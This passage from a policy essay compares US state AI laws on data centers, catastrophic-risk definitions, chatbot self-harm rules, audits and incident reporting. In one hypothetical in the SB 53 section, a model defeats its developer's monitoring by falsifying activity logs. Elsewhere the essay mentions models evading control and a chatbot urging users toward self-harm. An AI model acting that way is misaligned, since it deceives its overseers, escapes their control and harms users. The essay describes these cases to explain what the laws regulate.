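The Oklahoma definition leaves out companies that build their own generation for a project behind the utility's meter. A data center powered this way could train the same models as one that draws its power from the grid, but it doesn't raise the same worry about other customers' bills. The exemption would be hard to explain if the legislature had been thinking about dangerous models.

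Oklahoma's law covers facilities that could train a frontier model. If each chip performed 10^15 operations per second and used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, 75 megawatts would run 50,000 chips. At full speed, they would perform 10^26 operations in about 23 days. A law can therefore apply to the buildings where companies train the most capable models without being about those models.

A rule is also not necessarily a safety rule because it applies to operators of computing clusters. In the June 2024 draft of SB 1047, the pricing rules for developers also applied to cluster operators, though operators could still give public bodies and academic institutions free or discounted access. These rules covered the same clusters as the customer checks, but they were about fair access to a scarce resource. The final text dropped the pricing rules and kept the customer checks.

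The question is hardest to answer for a ban on new data centers. Brennen reports that legislators in two states passed moratorium bills in 2026. Maine's governor vetoed one, and New York's was awaiting Governor Hochul's decision in July. A long moratorium in enough states could slow the training of frontier models, whatever its sponsors intended. It would be a safety measure under this test if they wanted it for that reason, but not if they wanted to protect the water supply. The operative text could be identical in both cases, since a blanket ban doesn't need to distinguish between uses of a building. A reader would have to rely on the bill's findings and its sponsors' statements, which are weaker evidence than the wording of SB 1047's customer checks.

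### CalCompute

SB 53's section on a public computing cluster is harder to classify than Oklahoma's law because its text mentions safety. As enacted, the California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) directs a 14-member consortium, CalCompute, to design the cluster. The design is supposed to advance AI that is "safe, ethical, equitable, and sustainable", at a minimum by fostering research that benefits the public and by expanding access to computing resources. The consortium must report by January 1, 2027, and then dissolves. The section takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it.

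The rest of the section has little to do with preventing a catastrophe. The report must cover what the cluster would cost, who should be able to use it, and how it could help the state's technology workforce. Four members of the CalCompute consortium represent universities and national laboratories, three represent labor organizations, three come from groups such as ethicists and consumer advocates, and four are experts in technology and AI. No seats are reserved for experts in AI safety, weapons of mass destruction or the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. SB 1047, an earlier bill by SB 53's author, Senator Scott Wiener, would have reserved seats for these experts on a proposed Board of Frontier Models.

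When Governor Newsom signed SB 53, his summary of the law listed CalCompute under "Innovation" (Governor of California, 2025). That seems right, though there is some evidence that CalCompute is a safety measure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described the computing cluster in September 2025 as a way to support "AI research and safety testing". CalCompute's first listed objective in the June 2024 version of SB 1047 was to study the safe and secure deployment of large AI models.

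Few academics can afford to run large experiments on the most capable models, so a state might reasonably buy computing power for them to look for dangerous capabilities. That would be a safety provision. The question proposed above could be read to exclude it, because the danger would come from models trained elsewhere, but should probably be read to include it. SB 53 doesn't reserve any of CalCompute for this purpose. It leaves the consortium to recommend which users and projects the cluster should support, so as written, CalCompute is mainly a provision about access.

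California's public colleges are already considering their own AI computing for reasons unrelated to catastrophic risk. CalMatters' *Why California’s universities are setting up their own AI data centers* (2026) reports that the community college system has requested $21 million in state money for an AI network that would rely less on commercial products. College administrators and their advisers cite saving money, protecting data and not depending on a single vendor. These plans are separate from CalCompute, but under SB 53 the consortium should try to place the cluster within the University of California, where the same considerations are likely to matter.

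### The right to compute

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), enacted in April 2025 as SB 212, requires any government action that restricts the private ownership or lawful use of "computational resources" to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. The act defines these resources as any digital or analog tools that facilitate any form of computation. This definition seems to include pocket calculators, so the act's protection doesn't depend on what a model trained with the equipment could do. Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) places the act in a chapter on state agency actions affecting private property.

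One provision of the same act looks much more like an AI safety rule. When a "critical artificial intelligence system" controls all or part of a critical infrastructure facility, its deployer must develop a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognized standard, such as the federal government's AI risk framework.

This duty is weaker than it sounds because the deployer writes the policy after putting the system into use, a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough, and the act has no penalty for failing to write one. The act defines a critical system by its role in making a "consequential decision", which it does not define. It excludes technology that answers questions or generates content in natural language if an acceptable use policy bans unlawful content. This exclusion probably covers most chatbots built on frontier models.

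Montana Legislature's *SB 212* was stronger as introduced than as passed. It would have required deployers to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time, and to test a fallback plan for running the facility without AI. Its instruction to consider disruptions to critical infrastructure during a shutdown is very close to one in SB 1047. Legislators removed the shutdown requirement before passage, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*.

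Even the original duty would not have been a rule about computing power, because it applied to any AI system controlling a facility, however little compute went into training it. Montana's act therefore addresses computing power and safety in separate provisions, and a reader who saw only the title would miss the safety provision.

Supporters of these laws see a connection with bills on frontier models. Barkley and Chinault of the Abundance Institute, an advocacy group, argue that states should regulate harmful conduct rather than computing capacity. They say SB 1047 moved toward infringing the right to compute because it set conditions based on a system's scale and capabilities, without any demonstrated harm. They concede that its thresholds were meant to reach only the largest developers, but think the precedent would have made it easier to regulate at lower thresholds later. This is an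 objection to the policy, and it supports classifying SB 1047 as a safety bill, since they agree that it regulated models for what they might be able to do.

If a Montana agency adopted SB 1047's customer checks, a cluster operator could challenge them under the act. The state would have to show that collecting payment details and internet addresses was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The act's examples of compelling interests include fraud, harmful deepfakes, infrastructure controlled by AI and nuisances from data centers. They don't include catastrophic misuse of a model, but the list is open-ended, and preventing a mass-casualty attack would probably qualify.

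Other states have considered the same idea. An Ohio House committee reported out the Ohio General Assembly's *Ohio Right to Compute Act*, which also combines limits on regulating computation with risk policies for AI-controlled infrastructure. New Hampshire's version did not become law (Citizens Count, *HB 1124 (2026)*, 2026). These bills matter to anyone tracking the prospects of frontier AI regulation, but counting them as AI safety bills would group SB 1047 with laws that would make its customer checks harder to defend in court.

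## Tests based on harm: catastrophe only, or everyday harm too

The harms a bill is meant to prevent are usually better evidence of its purpose than the companies it covers. Almost everyone who sorts bills by harm would call a law against AI-assisted nerve agents a safety law, but they disagree about laws on chatbots that encourage teenagers to hurt themselves or software that rejects qualified job applicants.

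Alex Bores took the narrow position when he introduced New York's RAISE Act in early 2025. According to MultiState's *The RAISE Act* (2025), he accepted that AI raises other important concerns but thought separate legislation should deal with them. He said his own bill "just tries to reduce the chance that AI, intentionally or unintentionally, kills us all". Government Technology's *N.Y. State Bill Could Revive Dead California AI Bill* reports that a draft left out bias, discrimination and job displacement. Bores was working on other bills about discrimination and transparency.

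In the same article, Kate Brennan of the AI Now Institute, a policy research group, took the broad view, on which safety law should start with the harm AI does now. She supported efforts to hold large models accountable, but objected that a definition limited to catastrophes "overlooks the material risks that AI poses". Her examples included workplace surveillance, injuries to workers whose pace is set by an algorithm, and the strain data centers put on local power grids.

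Both camps use the same vocabulary. Under SB 1047, a "safety and security protocol" was a developer's plan for preventing mass casualties. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* uses the heading "Safety Protocols" for California's rules on how chatbots respond to suicidal users.

### The catastrophic-risk definition, element by element

SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk, which New York and Illinois share, has several elements, and a risk must meet all of them.

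The definition begins with a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's activities will "materially contribute" to a harm, so the harm need not have happened yet. In the text at AGORA, those activities include storing and using a frontier model as well as deploying it, so a company must also consider models it has never released. The model doesn't have to be the only cause. If a terrorist group makes a biological weapon with a model's expert help, that help still counts even though the group is also responsible.

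The harm must also be large, with either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or property damage and losses of over $1 billion. Property includes intangible property, so the definition could cover stolen data or cryptocurrency. The amended RAISE Act, published by the New York State Senate, adds that a fall in the value of equity doesn't count, so even a $100 billion drop in a developer's market value would not meet the threshold.

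All of this harm must arise from a single incident, a term the definitions don't explain. In that incident, the model must do at least one of three things:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight;
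- evade the control of its developer or user.

The cyberattack provision applies only when a model acts without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang used a model to shut down a regional power grid, directing it at every step, and 60 people died, the risk of such an attack would probably fall outside the definition. An Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, *Trump tried to block states from regulating AI*, gives a power outage and a large-scale hack as examples of the catastrophes these laws are meant to prevent. Under the enacted wording, such events seem to be covered only if the model acts largely on its own or escapes someone's control.

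The definition excludes lawful activity by the federal government, and harm from a model combined with other software if the model didn't materially contribute. It also excludes information that the public can get in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model.

The words "other than a foundation model" make SB 53's exclusion narrower than the one in California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which only required the alternative source to be something other than a covered model or its derivative. Under SB 1047, if a small, free model gave out the same weapon-making instructions as a large one, the large model's developer could have argued that the information was already public. That argument would fail under SB 53 because the small model is probably a foundation model too.

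SB 53's definition of "catastrophic risk" excludes some events that most people would call catastrophes. Suppose a hospital chain's dosing software runs on a frontier model, and one error kills 60 patients overnight. This single incident meets the threshold of more than 50 deaths, but a dosing error isn't a weapon, a cyberattack or one of the listed crimes, and the model hasn't evaded anyone's control. Because the definition covers only large-scale harm from a short list of causes, it doesn't fully define the narrow sense of AI safety.

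### How the definition changed

The table compares the enacted definition with three earlier ones. The July 2025 version of SB 53 is from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), and the RAISE Act as first passed is from a commentator's close reading, *RTFB the RAISE Act*. The Illinois wording is from the engrossed bill published by the Illinois General Assembly. "Weapons" means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

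| Version | People harmed | Financial harm | Must it be one incident? | Causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | "Mass casualties", with no number | At least $500 million, but not for weapons | No | Weapons; cyberattacks on critical infrastructure; crimes by a model under limited oversight; other harms of comparable severity |
| SB 53, July 2025 | More than 100 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | One "incident, scheme, or course of conduct" | Weapons; conducting or assisting a cyberattack; certain crimes with limited human intervention; evading control |
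| RAISE Act as passed (2025) | 100 or more killed or seriously injured | At least $1 billion | No | Weapons; crimes by a model with no meaningful human intervention |
| SB 53 as enacted, RAISE as amended, SB 315 | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Yes | Weapons; cyberattacks and four kinds of crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control |

SB 53's casualty threshold fell from 100 to 50 people between July and September 2025, which extended the law to smaller disasters. The committee's July summary describes the earlier threshold as more than 100 deaths, but the bill's text already counted serious injuries too.

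Another change, by contrast, narrowed the law. The July draft would have added up harm across a "scheme, or course of conduct", whereas the enacted law refers only to a single incident. Suppose a model acting on its own steals $20 million from each of 60 banks over a year. The July draft would probably have treated the thefts as one scheme totaling $1.2 billion. Under the enacted law, they look like 60 separate incidents, each far below the threshold. The same problem would arise if a model helped 60 unconnected poisoners make a chemical weapon and each of them killed one person.

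SB 1047 was the most open-ended of the four. Its last category covered any other grave harm to public safety and security "of comparable severity", which could plausibly have included the hospital deaths. The first RAISE Act had no such category, and it also limited a developer's responsibility for what other people did with its model. According to MultiState, the bill as introduced would have attributed a person's harmful act to the developer if the developer's activities had made the harm "substantially easier or more likely".

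The version that passed set three conditions instead. The developer's activities had to be a substantial factor in the harm, the person's conduct had to be reasonably foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and the harm had to be one that better design, security or safety measures could reasonably have prevented or mitigated. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this a narrower liability standard than SB 53's. The amended act's definition of catastrophic risk has no equivalent clause.

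The bills remained recognizably about the same subject despite these changes, including the move from 100 to 50 casualties in SB 53. Removing SB 53's list of causes would have changed it more, because the law would then have covered large accidents in hospitals, factories and transport as well as weapons and loss of control. The causes a bill names are therefore probably more useful for classifying it than the number of victims.

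### Sixty users and one chatbot

The broad position would put the following hypothetical case at the center of AI safety. A company runs a chatbot on its own frontier model. Over six months, the chatbot encourages 60 users who don't know one another to harm themselves, and each is seriously injured.

The 60 casualties in this case exceed SB 53's threshold of 50. The company could hardly call the risk unforeseeable, since California has a law about chatbots and self-harm. If the chatbot's encouragement made a real difference to what the users did, the model materially contributed to their injuries.

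The case fails the single-incident requirement because the injuries came from 60 conversations with different people on different days. A lawyer could argue that all the injuries came from one faulty update, and that its release was the incident. That argument might succeed, since SB 53 doesn't define "incident", but it stretches the ordinary meaning of the word.

Even if the argument succeeded, the case would not qualify, because encouraging self-harm isn't one of the listed causes. It isn't a cyberattack, extortion, theft or help with a weapon, and it would not normally be murder or assault if a human did it. Someone could argue that a chatbot that doesn't follow its developer's instructions has evaded control, but the company can still retrain it or switch it off. If failing to follow instructions were enough to count as evasion, nearly every malfunction would count too.

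SB 1047 might have treated this case differently. It didn't require the harm to come from a single incident. It also covered conduct under limited human oversight that would be a crime under California's Penal Code if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. Deliberately encouraging someone to commit suicide is a felony in California. If the chatbot had urged these users to kill themselves, a prosecutor could have argued that 60 serious injuries were "mass casualties". That would have been an aggressive reading of a bill about weapons of mass destruction, but the text allowed it. The first RAISE Act would have excluded the case because 60 is below its threshold of 100.

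SB 53 also sets a lower threshold for reporting. Developers must report "critical safety incidents", which include any loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, even to one person. Theft of a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) also counts if it leads to a single injury. The harm to the 60 users probably still falls outside this definition, again because the chatbot hasn't evaded control. But the narrow laws do cover harm to one person when the cause could produce something much worse.

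### Companion-chatbot laws

California's SB 243 fits the invented case far better. Governor Newsom signed it on October 13, 2025, two weeks after SB 53. It applies to operators of companion chatbots, which are roughly chatbots that can sustain a relationship with a user.

Under California Legislature's *Companion Chatbots*, operators may let a companion chatbot engage with users only if they maintain a protocol for dealing with suicidal thoughts and self-harm, which must include referring users to a crisis line or similar service. From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured because an operator broke the law can sue. Future of Privacy Forum adds that operators must publish their protocol and include the number of crisis referrals in their reports. They must also tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might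 be misled, and warn that companion chatbots may not suit minors.

Under SB 243, each of the 60 users in the invented case could sue if the company had no protocol and the lack of one led to their injuries. The law has no threshold for compute or casualties, so it would apply in the same way if only one user were injured or the chatbot ran on a much smaller model.

The bill lost some support on its way through the legislature. A California Legislature analysis says amendments replaced third-party audits with self-reporting and exempted smart speakers and video games. Some supporters evidently wanted an outside check on operators, as supporters of frontier AI legislation want one on developers.

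Other states followed with chatbot laws in 2026, including Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa, Nebraska and Oregon, according to the Associated Press. Connecticut bars companion chatbots from interacting with anyone under 18 unless the chatbot is programmed to guard against encouraging self-destructive behavior and gives parents tools to manage the child's use.

None of these is an AI safety law in the narrow sense, but they are probably the best examples of the broad sense, because they deal with deaths and injuries that follow from a model's own outputs. The technical problem is also related to the one in SB 53, since in both cases a developer has trained a model that may behave in ways nobody wanted. A company that can't reliably stop its chatbot from encouraging self-harm has some reason to doubt its control over more dangerous behavior.

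### Colorado's act and its replacement

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 extended the idea of safety further, to algorithmic discrimination, which usually involves no physical injury. It regulated "high-risk" systems that make or materially influence consequential decisions in areas such as employment, housing, credit, insurance and health care. Baker McKenzie's *Colorado Legislature Approves Comprehensive Rewrite of State AI Law* describes the 2024 act as partly modeled on the European Union's AI Act.

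Under the original Colorado AI Act, developers had to give deployers, the businesses using their systems, documentation on intended uses, testing, data governance and risks, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026). Deployers had to use reasonable care, tell consumers about consequential decisions and offer them a way to challenge the results. They could show reasonable care by running a risk-management program that followed the federal government's framework. The act also required impact assessments and incident reports. Apart from the consumer notices and challenges, much of this would be familiar to a frontier developer.

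Most of these duties never took effect. Governor Jared Polis had signed the act with reservations, and the legislature postponed it from February to June 2026. A working group he set up in October 2025 proposed a replacement in March 2026, and the legislature adopted it almost word for word, according to Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026). The new law, SB 26-189, dropped the duty of reasonable care, the annual impact assessments, the risk-management program and the references to algorithmic discrimination. Its main remaining requirement is that companies tell people when AI influences an important decision about them.

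Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored the 2024 act, criticized the loss of safety requirements, much as EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) did. Kiowa County Press' *‘Massive amounts of money’ doomed Colorado’s landmark 2024 AI law, sponsor says* quotes him describing the replacement as "whittled down to no testing, no requirements". The president of the Colorado Chamber, who served on the working group, praised the compromise.

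If EPIC is right that the legislature removed important safety requirements and left mostly notices, then a notice that an algorithm has rejected someone's loan application is presumably not much of a safety requirement, even in the broad sense. EPIC can therefore call the 2024 act a safety law without calling its replacement one. Colorado also passed its chatbot law in 2026, so on the broad view the state lost some safety rules and gained others that year. On the narrow view, it had no AI safety law before these changes and still has none.

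### Victims now and victims later

Brennan's objection to the narrow sense is serious. SB 53 does nothing specific for the 60 injured users, and calling it an AI safety law while classifying SB 243 as something else implies that their injuries aren't a safety matter. Other industries use the word more broadly. Aviation safety covers a passenger who breaks an arm in turbulence as well as a crash that kills everyone on board.

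Defenders of the narrow sense can answer that legislators can put laws in separate categories and still pass both kinds. California enacted SB 53 and SB 243 within two weeks of each other, and Bores sponsored bills of both kinds. Legislators have limited time, and a fight over frontier models could crowd out other bills, but these examples make it hard to argue that the narrow label alone leaves present victims unprotected.

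There are also good reasons to keep the two kinds of law apart. One is that legislators have less evidence about catastrophic harm than about everyday harm. The committee's July 2025 analysis of SB 53 quotes a warning about limited evidence from the *International AI Safety Report*, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report says that measures based on such evidence may prove ineffective or unnecessary, but that waiting for stronger evidence could leave society unprepared. A legislature writing rules on chatbots and self-harm faces much less of this dilemma because it can study injuries that have already happened.

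The remedies differ too. A person injured by a chatbot can sue under SB 243, and that threat gives operators a reason to be careful. After an attack that killed thousands of people, the developer might be unable to pay even a small part of the damages, and compensation would be a poor substitute for prevention anyway. Laws on catastrophic risk therefore have to rely more on what companies do beforehand.

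These reasons support having a separate category for catastrophic risk, but they don't show that only this category should be called "safety". The ordinary use of the word favors the broader definition, which includes everyday harm.

### Where the broad sense would stop

The main difficulty with the broad sense is that it covers much of what states do about AI. In MultiState's October 2025 count, the dozen safety bills plus the consumer-protection and deepfake bills total 365, if no bill appears in more than one group. That is a third of all the AI bills the firm was following, before adding any on chatbots or health insurance. If Brennan's concern about power grids is included, even Oklahoma's law on electricity contracts for data centers might qualify.

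Supporters of the broad sense could respond by counting only laws meant to prevent death or bodily injury, however few the victims. This would include SB 243 and SB 53 and exclude most deepfake bills, and it has a precedent in SB 53's own rules on critical safety incidents. But it would also exclude most of Colorado's 2024 act, which EPIC would want to include. Supporters could instead count laws that require companies to test for and reduce harm of any kind. That would include the 2024 act but might exclude a ban on sexual deepfakes, even though the victims of those deepfakes have as good a claim to protection as rejected job applicants.

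Either limit would make the broad sense easier to use, but it would also exclude some people whom AI is hurting now, which was the complaint against the narrow sense.

The narrow sense seems to work better for deciding whether a bill is *primarily* about AI safety, because it separates a small group of bills with a common purpose from the rest. It should still include bills that aim to prevent large-scale harm, even if they don't fit SB 53's exact definition. A bill to stop frontier models from causing mass deaths in hospitals would belong in the group, although the dosing failure described above is not a "catastrophic risk" under SB 53. When the purpose is only to describe a law, naming the harm is clearer. Readers would learn more from a tracker that listed SB 53 under "catastrophic risk" and SB 243 under "chatbots and self-harm" than from a debate over which bill is about safety.

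## Tests based on duties: evaluations, audits and incident reports

Under the duties test, a bill is about safety if it makes developers find, reduce and report dangerous behavior in their models. A bill that names severe harms in its definitions may still require very little of anyone. The test also doesn't depend on a bill's title. SB 53, for instance, is officially called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which doesn't mention safety.

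The duties that survive in a final bill are fairly good evidence of what the legislature was prepared to insist on, because duties cost companies money and opponents fight over them. Titles and findings are weaker evidence because sponsors can write almost any purpose into them.

### One model under SB 53

A company with $2 billion in annual revenue that trains a model well above the compute threshold is a large frontier developer, so it must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The text at AGORA lists ten subjects the framework must address, including capability thresholds, mitigations, the security of unreleased model weights, the use of outside assessors and incident response.

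The framework might include a threshold for biological weapons. To test whether the model crosses it, staff could give volunteers harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in making a pathogen. Suppose the volunteers complete 20% of the tasks alone and 55% with the model's help. SB 53 allows the company to set its threshold at double the unaided rate (40%), which the model crosses, or at triple (60%), which it does not.

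Say the company chose double, and promised in its framework that any model above the threshold would have a filter that blocks dangerous biology questions, and that outside experts would test the filter before release. The company's engineers are already using the model to write software, and SB 53 covers this internal use too. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, the company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. The public cannot obtain these summaries through a records request.

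The company must publish a transparency report when it releases the model. In addition to the basic facts required of every frontier developer, a large developer must summarize its risk assessments, their results, how much outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under the framework. It may redact trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety or cybersecurity, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it safely can.

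Some weeks later, the company discovers that a copy of the model running on its own servers has defeated its monitoring by falsifying activity logs. Even though nobody is hurt, this is a "critical safety incident" if it happened outside a test designed to elicit such deception and shows materially increased catastrophic risk. The exception for tests presumably exists so that developers have no reason to avoid running them. The company must report the incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the company must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

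California's attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation if the company fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident, makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk or doesn't follow its own framework. That maximum is 0.05% of this company's annual revenue. The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that concealed an incident would break the law without facing it.

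The company would violate its framework if it skipped the promised outside test of its filter, but it could avoid the violation by changing the framework first. SB 53 lets a developer make a material change as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The company could therefore drop the promise, release the model the next day and explain the change several weeks later, although its transparency report would have to disclose how much outsiders were involved.

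SB 53 clearly satisfies the "find" and "report" parts of the duties test. It satisfies the "reduce" part less well because it sets no minimum standard for safeguards. It mainly holds a company to its own promises while they remain in effect.

### What New York and Illinois change

New York's RAISE Act originally imposed a stricter duty to reduce risk. Orrick's *New York enacts landmark AI transparency law* (2026) describes a ban on deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk. Under that ban, the state could have penalized a developer for a dangerous release even if the developer had fully followed its own safety protocol.

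According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), the governor reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its whole text with California's. The resulting rewrite repealed the article that contained the deployment ban. New York still went further than California in other ways. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) explains that the law gives rulemaking power to a new office in the state's financial services department. The law also sets a maximum penalty of $3 million for repeat violations and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents.

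Illinois's SB 315 has the same deadline and the same higher penalty, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The reporting period can also start earlier than in California. Suppose the company in the example sees logs at noon on March 10, 2028, that give it a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and it confirms the incident on March 14. The Illinois General Assembly's enrolled act would require a report by noon on March 13, before the company was certain. California's deadline would be March 29 if the company "discovered" the incident only when it confirmed it.

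The larger change in Illinois is the annual audit. Starting January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later, the company must hire a third party to check its compliance with the act's section on frameworks and transparency. That section requires the company to follow its own framework, so the auditor must also check that. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. The company must let the auditor see unredacted documents, but can require the auditor to read them on company premises without taking notes.

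In the report, the auditor must state whether the company has substantially complied, describe any material deviations, and assess how well the company's internal controls work, including whether senior staff have real authority over them. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. In the example, an auditor should notice that the company skipped its promised outside test. Under SB 53, the attorney general might never learn of it unless an employee reported it.

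Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) similarly contrasts California and New York, where a developer describes how it uses third-party reviewers, with Illinois, where it must hire one. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) calls the Illinois requirement a move from transparency to verification. Illinois also lets a developer comply with its law through federal rules only if those rules require independent audits at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

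### Four things called evaluation

Digital Policy Alert's *Illinois General Assembly adopted Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) classifies SB 315 as a "testing requirement". The label is easy to misread, because an auditor could complete the Illinois audit without asking a model any questions. People use "evaluation", "testing" and "audit" for at least four different activities, which the table applies to the invented model.

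| Kind of evaluation | What the evaluator checks | Example in a law or bill | Possible result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability test | What the model can do | SB 53's assessments against the developer's own thresholds | Volunteers complete 55% of the tasks with the model and 20% without it |
| Compliance audit | Whether the developer followed the law and its own framework | SB 315's annual audit | The company skipped the outside test of its filter |
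| Adequacy judgment | Whether the safeguards are good enough for the danger | Assessments by licensed bodies in the federal Great American AI Act draft | The filter fails when users rephrase a question |
| Bias or impact assessment | How a deployed system affects the people it is used on | Impact assessments in Colorado's 2024 act | A hiring tool built on the model favors one group of applicants |

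A company could pass a compliance audit even if its safeguards weren't adequate. If its framework promised only a weak filter and it installed that filter, it complied, but the model may still be dangerous. SB 315's review of internal controls brings the Illinois audit a little closer to a judgment of adequacy. But the act's wording is about how the company manages compliance, and it doesn't direct the auditor to decide whether a model is safe enough to release.

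None of the three state frontier laws requires an outside body to make that decision. The Great American AI Act would have come closest. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft would have required large frontier developers to retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO) every six months to assess whether their risk-reduction efforts adequately addressed catastrophic risks.

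California adopted a voluntary version of the IVO idea in September 2026. SB 813, whose signed text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), directs the state's Government Operations Agency to set up a process by January 1, 2028 for designating AI auditors as IVOs. An IVO must have demonstrated expertise in assessing an AI system's risks and choosing the methods for doing so, which is the skill needed to judge adequacy. Under the act, no developer has to hire an IVO or undergo an audit as a condition of operating in California.

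An earlier version of the bill would have made the adequacy judgment a clearer part of the audit. It defined a "covered audit" to include both checks for compliance with state law and assessments against an "advanced safety standard", according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee. The signed act's definition mentions only audits of internal controls, processes or systems needed to comply with state law.

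California's AB 1405, signed the same day, regulates the people who carry out compliance audits. The signed text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) bars anyone not registered with the state from offering, selling or conducting a covered AI audit, starting in 2029. Registered auditors must explain what they could not check, keep their evidence for ten years and refuse to audit systems they helped to build. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the registry, after giving the auditor a chance to correct or contest the problem.

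AB 1405 covers audits of any AI system, so an auditor of hiring software might need to register too. It doesn't require anyone to commission an audit. If a developer subject to SB 53 chooses to use an outside auditor, the two new laws make that auditor more likely to be competent.

### Paid auditors and thin frameworks

In *Congress Should Do Something*, the legal researcher Charlie Bullock (2026) doubts that the Illinois audits will stay rigorous. The AI company chooses and pays its auditor, so he expects auditors to compete to cause their customers the least trouble. He argues that little except the uncertain prospect of a lawsuit after an accident would discourage a company from hiring a rubber-stamp auditor.

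SB 315 partly protects the auditor's independence. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. But the company could still hire a different auditor the year after a critical report, which gives an auditor with only a handful of possible clients a reason to be lenient. The act also requires the company to publish the report, with the lead auditor's signature and an account of the methods, so outsiders could at least spot a very superficial audit.

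Another possible reply is that companies also choose and pay the firms that audit their accounts. The head of the Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group, made this comparison in support of AB 1405, according to Citizen Portal, a website that covers public meetings. But accountants work to established standards and can lose their licenses. In the same report, a witness for the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill "premature" because AI auditing has no objective standards yet. If she is right, AI audits are not yet comparable to financial audits, though they might become so, and Bullock's worry applies until then.

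Bullock thinks SB 315's audit provisions are well designed but limited. He objects that the act gives Illinois no explicit power to write detailed rules, and that the state lacks the capacity to run an audit program for technology companies based elsewhere. He would prefer federal licensing, under which a regulator could revoke a lenient auditor's license.

California's auditor registry partly guards against lenient audits. Its rules probably won't cover an audit that only Illinois law requires, because AB 1405 appears to mean California law when it refers to compliance with "state law". California's legislature also loosened one of the rules most relevant to leniency. The bill's older digests describe a ban on auditors taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The signed text bans individuals from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit,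 so an auditor who hopes to be hired soon afterward still has a reason to be lenient.

Bullock separately criticizes SB 53, arguing that a company can satisfy it with a framework that covers every required subject in almost no detail. His example is xAI, whose "barebones" framework, he says, describes its risk practices in "cursory and general terms". He sees no realistic way for California to demand the level of detail that xAI's competitors provide.

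The attorney general could argue that a very thin framework is not a "compliant document", since SB 53 requires developers to describe how they approach each subject. That argument would probably work against a company that left a subject out, but it would be harder to win against a company that wrote two vague sentences on each subject, because the law doesn't say how detailed the descriptions must be. New York's rulemaking office might be able to set a standard of detail, though Bullock doubts that a state financial regulator can supervise California software companies as rigorously as the federal Commerce Department could.

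Audits would be of limited help with thin frameworks, because a company that promises very little gives an auditor little to check and can receive a clean report that is accurate. An adequacy judgment would address this more directly, since the assessor could find the promises themselves insufficient. That finding would still need consequences, and Bullock notes that the Great American AI Act draft didn't make clear what would happen to a developer whose safeguards an assessor found inadequate.

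### Training data, whistleblowers and hiring tools

California's AB 2013 is a hard case for the duties test because it requires transparency from AI model developers. They must post documentation about the data they used to train generative AI systems released to Californians since January 1, 2022, according to the summary of existing law in SB 53's final text.

The training data documentation that AB 2013 requires could help someone concerned about catastrophic risk. If a developer disclosed that it had trained a model on a large collection of virology papers, an outside expert would have a reason to test the model's knowledge of pathogens. But the developer wouldn't have to run that test, or change anything if the results were alarming. The documentation could be just as useful to a novelist looking for her books in the training data or a patient worried about medical records. AB 2013 is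 better classified as a general disclosure law, even though some of the disclosures may matter for safety.

Whistleblower protections also don't require a developer to test a model. SB 53 bars frontier developers from retaliating when employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents report certain problems. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the person who used it, and report quarterly to officers and directors.

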